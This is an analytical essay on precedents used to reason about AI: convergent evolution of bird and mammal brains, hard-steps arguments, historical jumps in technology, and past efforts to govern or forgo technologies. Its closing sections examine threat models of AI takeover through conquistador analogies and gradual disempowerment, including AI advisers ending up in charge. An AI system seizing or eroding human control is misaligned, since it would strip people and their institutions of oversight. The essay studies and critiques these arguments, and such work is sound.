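Apes and crows last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago. Whether they are independent cases of intelligence depends on what that lizardlike animal's brain already contained. Birds have no neocortex, but in the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten found circuits similar to those of the neocortex in the bird brain's dorsal ventricular ridge. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from their common ancestor. The anatomist Luis Puelles later found that the neocortex and the ridge grow from different parts of the embryo and concluded that they had evolved separately. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes how the two sides kept to their own methods for decades.

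Three papers published in *Science* in February 2025 added evidence. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues labeled new neurons in chick embryos at three stages and compared their development with that of mice and geckos. In all three animals, one group of neurons receives signals from the senses, another combines them and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain. But the circuit develops differently across these animals. In the chick's ridge, the receiving neurons form first, whereas in the mouse's neocortex other neurons form before them. Like Puelles, the researchers concluded that the circuits had evolved separately and converged.

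Their argument assumes that neurons inherited from a common ancestor still form in the same part of the embryo. This assumption calls for caution. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025) found that chicken neurons in two different regions come to use similar genes late in development, so a neuron's location does not always determine its type. Even so, they found that many excitatory neurons, which activate other neurons, have diverged between birds and other animals.

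Inhibitory neurons, which quiet other neurons, have changed much less. Zaremba and colleagues found that birds share most types of them with mammals and reptiles. Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that control which genes a cell uses, and found that these too were very similar across species in inhibitory neurons (*Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*).

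Experts still disagree about who was right. Maria Tosches told Quanta Magazine that the findings support Puelles, while Onur Güntürkün thought they were closer to Karten's ideas. Whether birds and mammals count as separate cases in a comparison of causes depends on what is being explained. They seem to be separate cases of how an animal can assemble a complex sensory circuit, but they are not separate cases of how inhibitory neurons evolved, because both inherited those neurons from a common ancestor. Corvids and parrots are even less separate, since they are fairly close relatives within the birds.

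### Using separate origins to judge how hard AI is

Some people have argued from these origins that intelligence can't be very hard to build. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI to flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible before engineers built aircraft. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, break the argument into steps. Evolution produced human intelligence, so it can't have been extremely hard for evolution to produce. If a blind process could do this without extraordinary luck, engineers should not find it extremely difficult either, and they will probably succeed before long.

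The weak point is inferring from evolution's success on Earth that success was not hard. Suppose only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces human-level intelligence. Anyone who asks how hard it was would still live on one of the planets that did. Observers will always find that intelligence evolved at least once, so they can't learn the odds from that fact.

Observers will always find that intelligence evolved in their own lineage, but they won't necessarily find it in others, such as those of crows and octopuses. Shulman and Bostrom therefore give more weight to intelligence that evolved outside the human line. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that tool use and flexible learning would appear in such a lineage on 90% of planets with observers if these abilities evolve easily, but on only 0.1% if they are very hard to evolve. Finding them in octopuses would then have a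 likelihood ratio of 900 in favor of easy evolution. Someone who had given easy evolution a 10% chance should raise it to 99%.

This reasoning uses the self-sampling assumption, which treats us as a random sample of all observers. Some philosophers add the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to hypotheses under which more observers like us exist. That assumption favors the view that intelligence evolves easily by a factor of up to 10^1000 in the example above, so evidence from animals hardly matters. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that people may object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence.

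Even under the self-sampling assumption, a separate origin is informative only about what happened after the lineages split.

| Lineages compared with humans | Last common ancestor | What both lineages inherited |
|---|---|---|
| Elephants | about 100 million years ago | a mammal's brain |
| Corvids | about 300 million years ago | a simpler vertebrate brain |
| Octopuses | at least 560 million years ago | a very simple nervous system |

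All these animals inherited neurons, whose evolution could have required extraordinary luck. They may also have inherited less visible features that were just as important. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, which their common ancestor already had. In Mackie's terms, such shared features are part of the causal field, so comparing these animals cannot show whether the features mattered.

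The animals also fall short of human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a crow's way of thinking may not scale up to a human's, much as a chess program can beat people at chess but do nothing else. No other lineage has reached human level, but this is weak evidence that the step from animal to human intelligence is hard, because humans may have taken the niche another such species would have filled.

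### The hard-steps debate

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that intelligence is probably very rare. The sun could keep Earth habitable for about 5.5 billion years, by the estimate Shulman and Bostrom use, and humans appeared after more than four billion. Carter saw no reason for evolution to run on the same timescale as the sun. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, humans should have appeared earlier. He concluded that intelligence probably takes far longer to evolve than most planets stay habitable, and that Earth was lucky.

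Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, defines a *hard step* as an essential step that is unlikely to happen in the time available. The chance of completing n such steps in order by time t is proportional to tⁿ. On planets where all the steps were completed within a habitable period T, the share that finished by time t is therefore

(t/T)ⁿ

With 1.1 billion of Earth's 5.5 billion years left, t/T is 0.8.

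| Hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |

Earth's history is consistent with a handful of hard steps but not with dozens. Shulman and Bostrom use the same model to argue that at most one hard step is likely to have happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If there were five hard steps and the last has just finished, the chance that any of the other four fell within that period is about 0.5%. This makes a long series of lucky accidents in recent brain evolution unlikely, but it doesn't limit how hard a single step in that period could have been.

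*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) draws on the shared history of life and Earth's surface to argue that there may have been no hard steps at all. Humans could not have lived on Earth until conditions such as the level of oxygen in the air were suitable, which took billions of years. Their late arrival would then reflect slow changes in the planet instead of a long wait for lucky mutations. The paper concludes that something like humans was more likely to evolve than Carter thought, though not that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable.

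If that is right, the timing of human evolution is poor evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve. Intelligence could still be hard to evolve, because a suitable environment may be necessary but not sufficient. The bound on recent hard steps is also less secure, since it comes from the same model.

### What engineers have found since

Engineers have since tested directly how hard it is to build intelligence. By late 2026, AI systems could prove famous open conjectures in mathematics and do software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Shulman and Bostrom defined human-level AI as matching people in virtually every domain, which is a higher standard. But many abilities that once seemed to require a human mind have turned out not to be extremely difficult to engineer, so an argument from evolution is no longer needed to show this.

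Engineers did not build AI by simulating evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating the nervous systems in our evolutionary past within a year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, not counting any reduction from more efficient methods. A million chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second would supply 10^21, or one ten-billionth of the lower figure.

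We can infer little from this success about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. The argument uses what evolution can do easily as evidence of what engineers can do, and it does not work in reverse. For example, engineers built radios, although no known animal has evolved one.

AI is not another independent origin of intelligence either. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and the design of neural networks began with ideas about the brain, so comparing AI with people raises Galton's problem again. If a language model and a person reason in similar ways, the model may have picked up the habit from human writing, so the similarity is weak evidence that every intelligent system would reason that way. A system trained without human examples, such as a program that learns a board game only by playing against itself, would be a better test. But its ability may be limited to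 that game, the same doubt that Shulman and Bostrom raised about the crow.

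## Technology precedents for AI progress and AI restraint

People who forecast what AI will do cite past technologies more often than they cite other species. They use the technologies as precedents to argue that AI will advance in sudden jumps, that it will take decades to change the economy, or that governments could hold it back.

### Sudden jumps in progress

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) counted sudden jumps in older technologies to estimate how likely they are in AI. It collected data on 38 trends in 21 areas, such as ship size, explosives and chess programs. It looked for records far above the earlier trend and measured the size of each jump by how many years early it came. In its example, a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress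 in five years, or a jump of 95 years.

A jump counted as large if it was worth at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new record broke from it. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust.

| Event | Measure | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 |
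| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude reached | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | longest bridge span | over 100 |
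| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one such jump. The other 26 are the negative cases, including the ratings of chess programs, the energy of particle accelerators and the capacity of transatlantic cables. Penicillin caused no jump in American deaths from syphilis. AlexNet, an image-recognition program that made deep learning famous in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

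The researchers searched for developments that seemed abrupt and kept the ones that proved smooth, so they did not select purely on the outcome. But the study includes few ordinary trends that nobody would have suggested as candidates, so they treat 32% as a loose upper bound for technology in general.

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of the history of technology, whose editors were probably not thinking about jumps. Sempere read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. Twelve of the jumps seemed big. Sempere guessed that a third of the 12 would count as large and robust after a closer look, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%. AI Impacts had already studied seven of the technologies that Sempere thought had plausibly made big jumps and found large, robust jumps in three,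 which gives the guess some support. But such lists rarely include failed and forgotten technologies, so this count mostly misses them too.

Sempere then adjusted the figures for AI by intuition, giving it a 30% chance of ever having a large, robust jump and, if it is the kind of technology that has one, a 2% chance per year. Taken literally, these figures imply about a 10% chance of a jump in AI within 20 years. The figures for a typical technology, 10% and 1%, imply about a 2% chance.

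Whether an invention looks like a sudden jump can depend on the measure and on the curve used for the earlier trend. Nuclear weapons released far more energy per kilogram than older explosives, but they were not clearly a cheaper way to blow things up. The ship *Great Eastern* was 400 years early if ship size normally grows exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years early on a curve that fits British warships of the time, which were growing faster than that. Someone who picks the measure and the curve after seeing the data can make many inventions look either sudden or smooth.

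### Where jumps happened

The study also compared the trends that jumped with those that did not. The table counts all jumps of more than ten years, robust or not.

| What the trend measures | Trends | Jumps | Trends with a jump of at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as ship size | 16 | 73 | 11 |
| A technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| How well a product does its main job | 6 | 2 | 0 |
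| Anything else | 8 | 5 | 1 |

Jumps were far more common in features that are useful but not a product's main purpose. Grace (2020) asks whether this is because few people are trying to maximize them. A single enthusiast can then leap ahead, as the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel did with his ship the *Great Eastern*, which lost money for years. If that is the reason, AI should be less prone to jumps in the abilities that companies compete hardest to improve. But the 73 jumps are not all independent, because several of the trends measure tall structures in different ways, and the same pyramids and towers set records in more than one.

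Grace also noticed that jumps tend to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. In 15 trends the rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, the record temperature rose by 5.7 kelvins a year, up from 0.41. A jump may therefore be a warning that more fast progress is coming.

Transatlantic flight suggests how smooth trends can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' first airplane flew at about 30 miles per hour, a speed ocean liners reached around 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But airplanes could not cross until their range reached some 1,600 miles, and by then they were about four times as fast as the liners. Someone tracking both range and speed could have anticipated the jump.

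### The forecast for AI

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* applied this history to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. It found no convincing reason to think a large jump near AGI is more likely than the "extremely low base rate for all technologies" suggests. Some people expected a jump because developers can copy a finished system cheaply, but the paper argued that this is true of all software and that each copy usually replaces a slightly worse program. It also addressed the argument that AI might speed up its own improvement, replying that feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate.

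The forecast is now mainly of historical interest. The group had confirmed only about five jumps of more than ten years when it made the forecast, and by 2020 Grace thought large jumps were more common than the earlier work had suggested.

AI has since improved enormously, but along trends that people could partly predict. Scaling laws predict a model's performance from the resources used to train it. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, reported that these laws still held and that gains still tracked investment. American private investment in AI rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025, according to *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026). The recent AI proofs of famous conjectures are compatible with steady improvement, even though they look like a jump, because a proof is either complete or not. Airplanes likewise improved steadily until they could cross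 the Atlantic.

The absence of a large jump would not be very reassuring, because measuring jumps in years of progress makes them look small in a fast-moving field. Conventional explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT to twice its power, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, or roughly 11 doublings more. In a field that doubles every year, the same leap would equal about 11 years of progress, barely enough to count as a moderate jump in the study.

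### Slow spread through the economy

A technology can improve quickly and still take a long time to change how people work. Economists often make this point about *general-purpose technologies*, such as steam power and electricity, which have uses throughout the economy.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares industrial revolutions to explain why one country overtakes another economically. Many historians had looked at which country led in new industries, such as textiles in the first Industrial Revolution or chemicals in the second. Ding argues that the winner was the country that spread a general-purpose technology through its whole economy fastest. Japan is a negative case, because it led in important new industries in the late twentieth century but did not overtake the United States.

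Ding's comparison covers only three revolutions, and they influenced one another. It also explains which country gains most from a technology, not how long the technology takes to spread. It gives a reason to watch adoption as well as invention, but it doesn't show that AI will spread slowly.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI's use to lag decades behind its abilities in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, because organizations and regulators change slowly. They distinguish the invention of new methods, such as language models, from the development of products built on them and the spread of those products. Their term "normal technology" includes even electricity and the internet, so it allows for AI to transform society.

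AI adoption has been fast when measured by the number of people who use it. Anthropic (2025) reported that 40% of American employees used AI at work, up from 20% in 2023, and that the internet took around five years to reach the adoption level AI reached in two. Electricity took more than 30 years to spread from cities to farm households. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that AI had spread faster in the United States than the personal computer or the internet. But it also found wide gaps in use. More than half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates used AI, compared with under 10% in many poorer countries. Within the United States, reported use was 18% in the information sector and 1.4% in construction and agriculture.

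*AI and the Two Margins of Work* describes the pace of AI progress as fast but not unprecedented. It counts six years from AlexNet to the first usable product, GPT-2 in 2019, and about four more to ChatGPT. Personal computing took just as long to get from the microprocessor in 1971 to the Apple II in 1977 and the IBM PC in 1981. Electricity took 14 years to reach its first usable product. These intervals depend on the starting point, though. Researchers were already building neural networks in the 1950s, and if we count from then, AI took far longer than electricity.

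The effects on the economy have been slower to appear. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found that AI had changed productivity and employment only modestly, much less than experiments had suggested it could. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of companies that use ChatGPT, warns against treating rapid adoption as a sign of immediate gains, since firms still have to find uses for the technology and reorganize around it. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* cites an early exception, a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI.

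These figures do little to settle the argument. Electricity took decades to measurably raise productivity, so we should expect a delay even if AI later transforms the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that people are adopting AI faster than the precedents suggest, but that the missing economic effects are consistent with either a slow process or the early part of a fast one. A better test would be whether firms get from first use to higher output faster than they did with electricity.

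The precedents also have a selection problem. People usually call something a general-purpose technology after it has changed the economy, so the list leaves out technologies that looked promising but failed. The choice among successes matters too. An analyst who picks steam and electricity would expect a wait of decades, but Makrehchi describes adoption getting faster with each wave from personal computers to the internet, mobile phones and AI. Averaging all these technologies would hide that trend.

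Unlike the earlier technologies, AI might also help with its own adoption. A capable system might work out how a company should use it and learn the job as it goes, whereas a dynamo could not redesign a factory to use electricity. Those who expect rapid change think this could remove much of the usual delay. No precedent shows whether it would, because AI's combination of features has not been observed before. Hospitals and courts might still refuse to use a system that could install itself. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that gradual effects would not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. That is right, since a technology could spread slowly at first and still end up doing things that no earlier one did.

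### Do new technologies always start out weak?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, use a related historical claim, that early versions of a technology are always poor, as one reason to think that AGI might need far more computing power than a brain. They estimated a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less. To get this figure, they listed ten things that would have to happen, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the ten probabilities. The lowest, at 16%, was that running the AI would become cheap enough.

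Many precedents fit the claim. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. But a single exception refutes a claim about what "always" happens. The first nuclear weapons were extremely expensive, at about $23 billion for the whole project in 2018 dollars, but they were clearly not weak. A defender could exclude them because they were hardly a general-purpose technology, but would need to justify the exclusion on grounds other than that they contradict the claim.

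Even if the claim is true, we cannot infer from it how long a technology stays weak. GPT-2 had little practical use, but ChatGPT followed less than four years later, and people could use it at once on computers and phones they already owned. The 2043 forecast is about a much higher standard, and adoption figures cannot refute it. But they show that a poor first version is weak evidence for a slow start.

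### Technologies that governments tried to control

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the American research organization RAND, Vermeer (2024) compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, and also because they differ from one another. The outcome is whether governance worked, and the conditions include how many resources the technology requires, how dangerous it is, whether people agree on the danger, and whether there are physical things to control.

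The internet is not really a case of restraint, since the American government paid for much of the early work and then deliberately handed control to private organizations. The other three histories contain at least five episodes in which somebody tried to restrict a technology. Vermeer's account suggests roughly this table:

| Episode | Scarce materials to control | Agreement on the rules | Did the restriction hold? |
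|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, since 1968 | yes | mostly | mostly |
| Encryption, around 1979 | no | yes | for a time |
| Encryption, 1990s | no | no | no |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | no | yes | yes |
| Edited human embryos, 2018 | no | disputed | no |

Agreement correlates with the outcome much more closely than scarcity of materials does. When scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, many worried about creating dangerous microbes. They halted some experiments voluntarily, and laboratories everywhere observed the pause. About 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, then met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on rules for resuming the work.

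The two encryption episodes are the closest to a matched pair. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, first tried to stop academic research on codes and provoked a public outcry. In 1979 it began talking with universities instead, and they came to accept that some security review was legitimate. By the 1990s that agreement had largely collapsed, and the government soon gave up most of its export controls. The controls did lasting damage because engineers had built deliberately weak "export-grade" codes into products, and researchers were still finding security holes linked to them in 2023.

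However, the demand for encryption changed too. Before the 1970s hardly anyone outside the government needed encryption, but by the 1990s banks, hospitals and online shops all did. As Mill pointed out, laws have causes of their own, and commercial demand may have ended both the agreement and the controls.

The episodes are also judged by different standards of success. Vermeer counts it as a success that dozens of states capable of acquiring nuclear weapons have not done so, even though ten have. In 2018 a single Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies from edited embryos and went to prison for it, and that episode counts as a failure. The limits on editing embryos may have worked too if success only requires most potential users to comply, while nuclear controls failed long ago if one violation is enough for failure.

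Vermeer recommends different governance models for different kinds of AI. International controls like those on nuclear technology might suit AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on hardware that inspectors can monitor. Something closer to the rules on genetic engineering might suit AI that is dangerous but widely accessible. This is more careful than asking which technology AI resembles overall, but it leaves each kind of AI with only one precedent. To know whether monitoring hardware makes nuclear-style controls work, we would need to look at other expensive technologies with hardware to monitor, including some that governments failed to control, and none of the four precedents is a failure of that kind.

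### Technologies that states declined to pursue

Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) introduced a much larger set of cases he had collected of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but no one built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. States considered or began some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs, most of which ended without a bomb. Maas later said the list had about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed more research.

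Maas argues that we underestimate how common restraint is. Weapons that states chose not to build get less attention than the ones they built, and people tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. These are good reasons to think the list of cases of restraint is incomplete, but even an incomplete list refutes the claim that states always build whatever might give them an advantage.

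Maas's set of cases cannot show how often restraint occurs, or why, because it contains only positive cases. Some of these cases also involve no decision to hold back. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for gasoline cars as more masculine and better for touring, but batteries were also far worse than gasoline engines for long trips. If buyers gave up electric cars for that reason, the decline was ordinary competition. Other projects ended because of cost or bureaucratic infighting, and a government that wants to restrain AI can learn little from those.

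According to Maas, restraint by a single country was more likely when a technology took a long time to develop, with an uncertain payoff and no profitable uses along the way, when one institution controlled it, and when the public disliked it. He considers these conditions weaker or absent for AI. The first atomic bomb took years of uncertain work and had no profitable uses along the way, and one government controlled it and still built it, so those three conditions are not sufficient for restraint. Control by one institution is also not necessary, at least for a temporary pause, since many independent laboratories observed the pause on recombinant DNA research.

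Another condition, how much the people able to build a technology expected to gain from it, fits more of the cases. Teller's giant bomb offered little military value beyond that of smaller bombs. Encryption became more valuable every year, and the controls on it collapsed. Recombinant DNA was valuable too, but its researchers only had to postpone their work. The abandoned nuclear programs fit less well, because atomic weapons plainly had military value. Some of those states may have relied on an ally's weapons or yielded to pressure from other governments, in which case their restraint depended on what other countries did.

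This explanation also comes from cases whose outcomes are already known, and it is easy to decide afterward that an abandoned technology never promised much. A fair test would use estimates that officials and engineers wrote before the decision, both for technologies they built and for those they dropped. If expected gain matters, AI as a whole resembles encryption in the 1990s much more than death dust, because companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in it and a large share of employees already use it. A ban on one dangerous ability that few customers want would cost companies much less, and the abandoned weapons are better precedents for such a ban.

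## Conquest, institution and species precedents for AI takeover

None of the technologies in those precedents could have seized power from its makers. People who fear that AI systems might do so look instead to small armies that conquered empires, states that stopped depending on their citizens, and humans, who now decide the fate of every other ape.

### Three conquerors

Kokotajlo used three conquests to argue that an AI system might be able to take over the world with a much smaller technological advantage than many people assume it would need. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace, and ruled the country two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered Peru in 1532 with 168 soldiers, ambushed the Inca emperor at a meeting and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque helped plan how Portugal, then a small and fairly poor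 kingdom, would seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, and he later captured many of them.

| | Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | Afonso, Indian Ocean, 1506–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European soldiers | about 500 at first | 168 at first | usually about 1,000 |
| Goal | an empire of several million people | a larger empire | strategic ports |
| Advantage in weapons | steel armor, horses, guns | steel armor, horses, guns | better ships, armor and cannons, though some enemies had more guns |
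| Local allies | yes | yes | yes |
| Conflict among the conquerors | yes | yes | yes |
| Epidemic among the defenders | yes | yes | no |
| Civil war or revolt among the defenders | yes | yes | no |

These cases show that conquerors don't need good information at the start or a united side. Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he landed. The Spanish governor sent an army to arrest him, Pizarro's men fought a civil war in the middle of their conquest, and Afonso took Malacca against a rival's orders. Competing AI systems may therefore not keep one another in check.

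Kokotajlo credits the conquests to better technology and to strategic and diplomatic cunning, which the conquerors had learned from earlier expeditions. Diplomacy mattered because local allies did most of the fighting. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The Spaniards had gained control of one side in a war between two large armies, and they later betrayed their allies. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might likewise begin as a conflict between people with AI advisers and people without them, and end with the advisers in charge.

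Whether the advantages were modest depends on how an analyst codes them. Europeans had used horses, steel swords and tight infantry formations since ancient times, but indigenous American armies had nothing to match them, and some military historians consider the gap overwhelming. If they are right, Mexico and Peru are not examples of a modest advantage. Afonso's campaigns are a better example on land, but at sea his warships could defeat almost anything in the region.

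### Was disease necessary?

Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that Kokotajlo had underrated smallpox. The disease killed enormous numbers of indigenous Americans and mostly spared the Spaniards, many of whom were immune. It probably reached the Incas before Pizarro did, and by the usual account it killed their emperor and his heir, setting off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. If smallpox destroyed these empires, their fall is a precedent for the effects of pandemics rather than for conquest by cunning.

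Afonso had no epidemic to help him. By the method of agreement, his success eliminates disease as a necessary condition, provided that his case has the same outcome as the others. If the outcome is "a small force captures valuable territory from much larger powers", Afonso is a positive case and disease was not necessary. If it is "a small force takes over an empire of millions", he is not a positive case, because he took ports. The two remaining cases both had an epidemic, so disease could still be necessary for conquests of that kind, the kind that most resembles an AI takeover.

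The order of events in Mexico leaves unclear how much the conquest depended on smallpox. Cortés captured the emperor before smallpox struck the capital, which suggests he could achieve a lot without it. But the Aztecs then drove him out with heavy losses, and he took the city only after the epidemic. He had also gathered many more allies by then, so the failed and successful attempts differ in at least two ways.

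A defender of the original argument can point out that Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as the capital had, so even if an epidemic had killed 90% of the defenders, they would still have outnumbered his troops about a hundred to one. This assumes that a state loses strength in proportion to its population, but a state that loses its commanders and its harvest may be unable to organize any defense. Still, an epidemic isn't sufficient for conquest. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and no small band of foreigners took over a European kingdom as a result.

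In response to the objection, Kokotajlo limited the conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. The defenders were somewhat divided in all three cases, since even Afonso exploited local conflicts to win allies. But almost every region has local conflicts, so the cases would probably have shared this feature even if it hadn't contributed to the conquests. A forecast for AI that requires a crisis as severe as the Inca civil war also has to explain why AI would arrive during such a crisis or how it would cause one.

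### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denied that he had picked three lucky conquerors out of many, and argued that the conquistadors did not have "many failed attempts and a few successes". But their contemporaries often failed, as did Afonso.

| Attempt | Lasting local allies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Afonso at Aden, 1513 | no | The defenders beat back his assault. |
| Portuguese at Tunmen, China, 1521 | no | A Ming fleet expelled them. |
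| Pánfilo de Narváez in Florida, 1528 | no | Of about 300 men who marched inland, four reached Mexico. |
| Hernando de Soto in southeastern North America, 1539–43 | few | He died, and about half of his 600 men escaped to Mexico. |
| Spain against the Mapuche of Chile, from the 1550s | some | The Mapuche destroyed the main Spanish towns in their territory after 1598 and stayed independent until the 1880s. |

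De Soto's case counts most against the proposed explanation. He had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru, he had horses and steel, and he copied the tactic of taking rulers hostage, but he conquered nothing. Technology and experience together were not sufficient. Adding disease doesn't make them sufficient either, since the Mapuche had also suffered epidemics and still resisted conquest.

Tunmen is a weaker counterexample because the Portuguese there were defending a trading base, not trying to conquer China. Still, it shows that a strong, organized state could defeat them at sea. They settled in Macau in 1557 with Chinese permission and paid rent.

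Unlike most of the failed conquerors, the successful ones had lasting local allies. This may be partly because people join whoever seems to be winning, and allies were not enough in the Mapuche war. The Aztecs and Incas may also have been easier to conquer because each had a ruler whose capture disrupted a whole empire, whereas the Mapuche had no such ruler. The Mapuche also had time to learn, and became skilled horsemen. Both explanations still need testing on other cases.

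Kokotajlo found Afonso through a kind of test. After thinking of Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted that there would be similar stories from the same period and looked for one. But this test was easy to pass because it required only one more success, and a search for failures would have succeeded too. If there had been 30 other expeditions, each with a 10% chance of a spectacular result, a search would have found at least one success 96% of the time.

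The three Iberian conquests were also not independent, since they happened so close together and Pizarro probably learned from Cortés. Kokotajlo reasonably takes this clustering as a sign that more than luck was involved. However, anything peculiar to Spain and Portugal at the time, such as their ships or their long wars against Muslim states, fits all three cases equally well.

The essay's most cautious claim is that a small force can occasionally take over a large region without overwhelming resources. The failures don't refute this, since one clear case is enough to establish it. But the cases don't show how often such attempts succeed, and they are only weak evidence about which of the conquerors' advantages an AI system would need.

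### States that need their citizens less

AI might also take power from people without conquest. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI systems filled these roles better, governments would lose that reason to care what citizens want, even if elections continued.

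*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) uses the precedent of the *rentier state*, which lives on payments from abroad, usually for oil, instead of taxing its own people. According to Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, the idea goes back to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy, who observed that such a government can bribe or coerce its critics without depending on anyone's taxes. Drago and Laine predict the same for states and companies that earn their money from AI. They point to the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has about $24 trillion of untapped minerals and where nearly three-quarters of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

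*The Intelligence Curse* treats Norway, which has saved more than $300,000 per citizen from its oil, as the main exception to the resource curse. It attributes these savings to the strong democracy and honest bureaucracy that Norway had before the oil was found. A reader objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show this. Norway is also a mild test of the theory because its government still needs taxpayers. Oil supplies about 30% of its revenue, compared with about 75% in Saudi Arabia.

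Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, found a closer match. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, one of the fastest declines in the world. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and most people lived in abject poverty.

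These figures contradict a common version of the argument. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. Oman's rulers did have an incentive in the 1960s and 1970s, when they faced a mass movement that wanted to overthrow them. Eibl and Hertog argue that the rulers expanded public services to win people over.

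| State | Large resource income | Strong democracy before the income | Mass movement to replace the regime | Broad public services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Oman | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Equatorial Guinea | yes | no | no | no |

Resource income is therefore not sufficient for neglect, and there seem to be at least two ways to avoid it. The table cannot show whether resource income does any harm, because all three states have it.

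Eibl and Hertog also tested their explanation on countries around the world. In the 15 years after a threat of this kind appeared, secondary school enrollment in oil-rich states was 15 percentage points higher than in oil-rich states without such a threat. Separatist movements had no such effect, presumably because better schools don't satisfy people who want their own country. Threats also had no such effect in states without oil, where rulers have to choose between paying for soldiers and paying for services.

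### What research says about the resource curse

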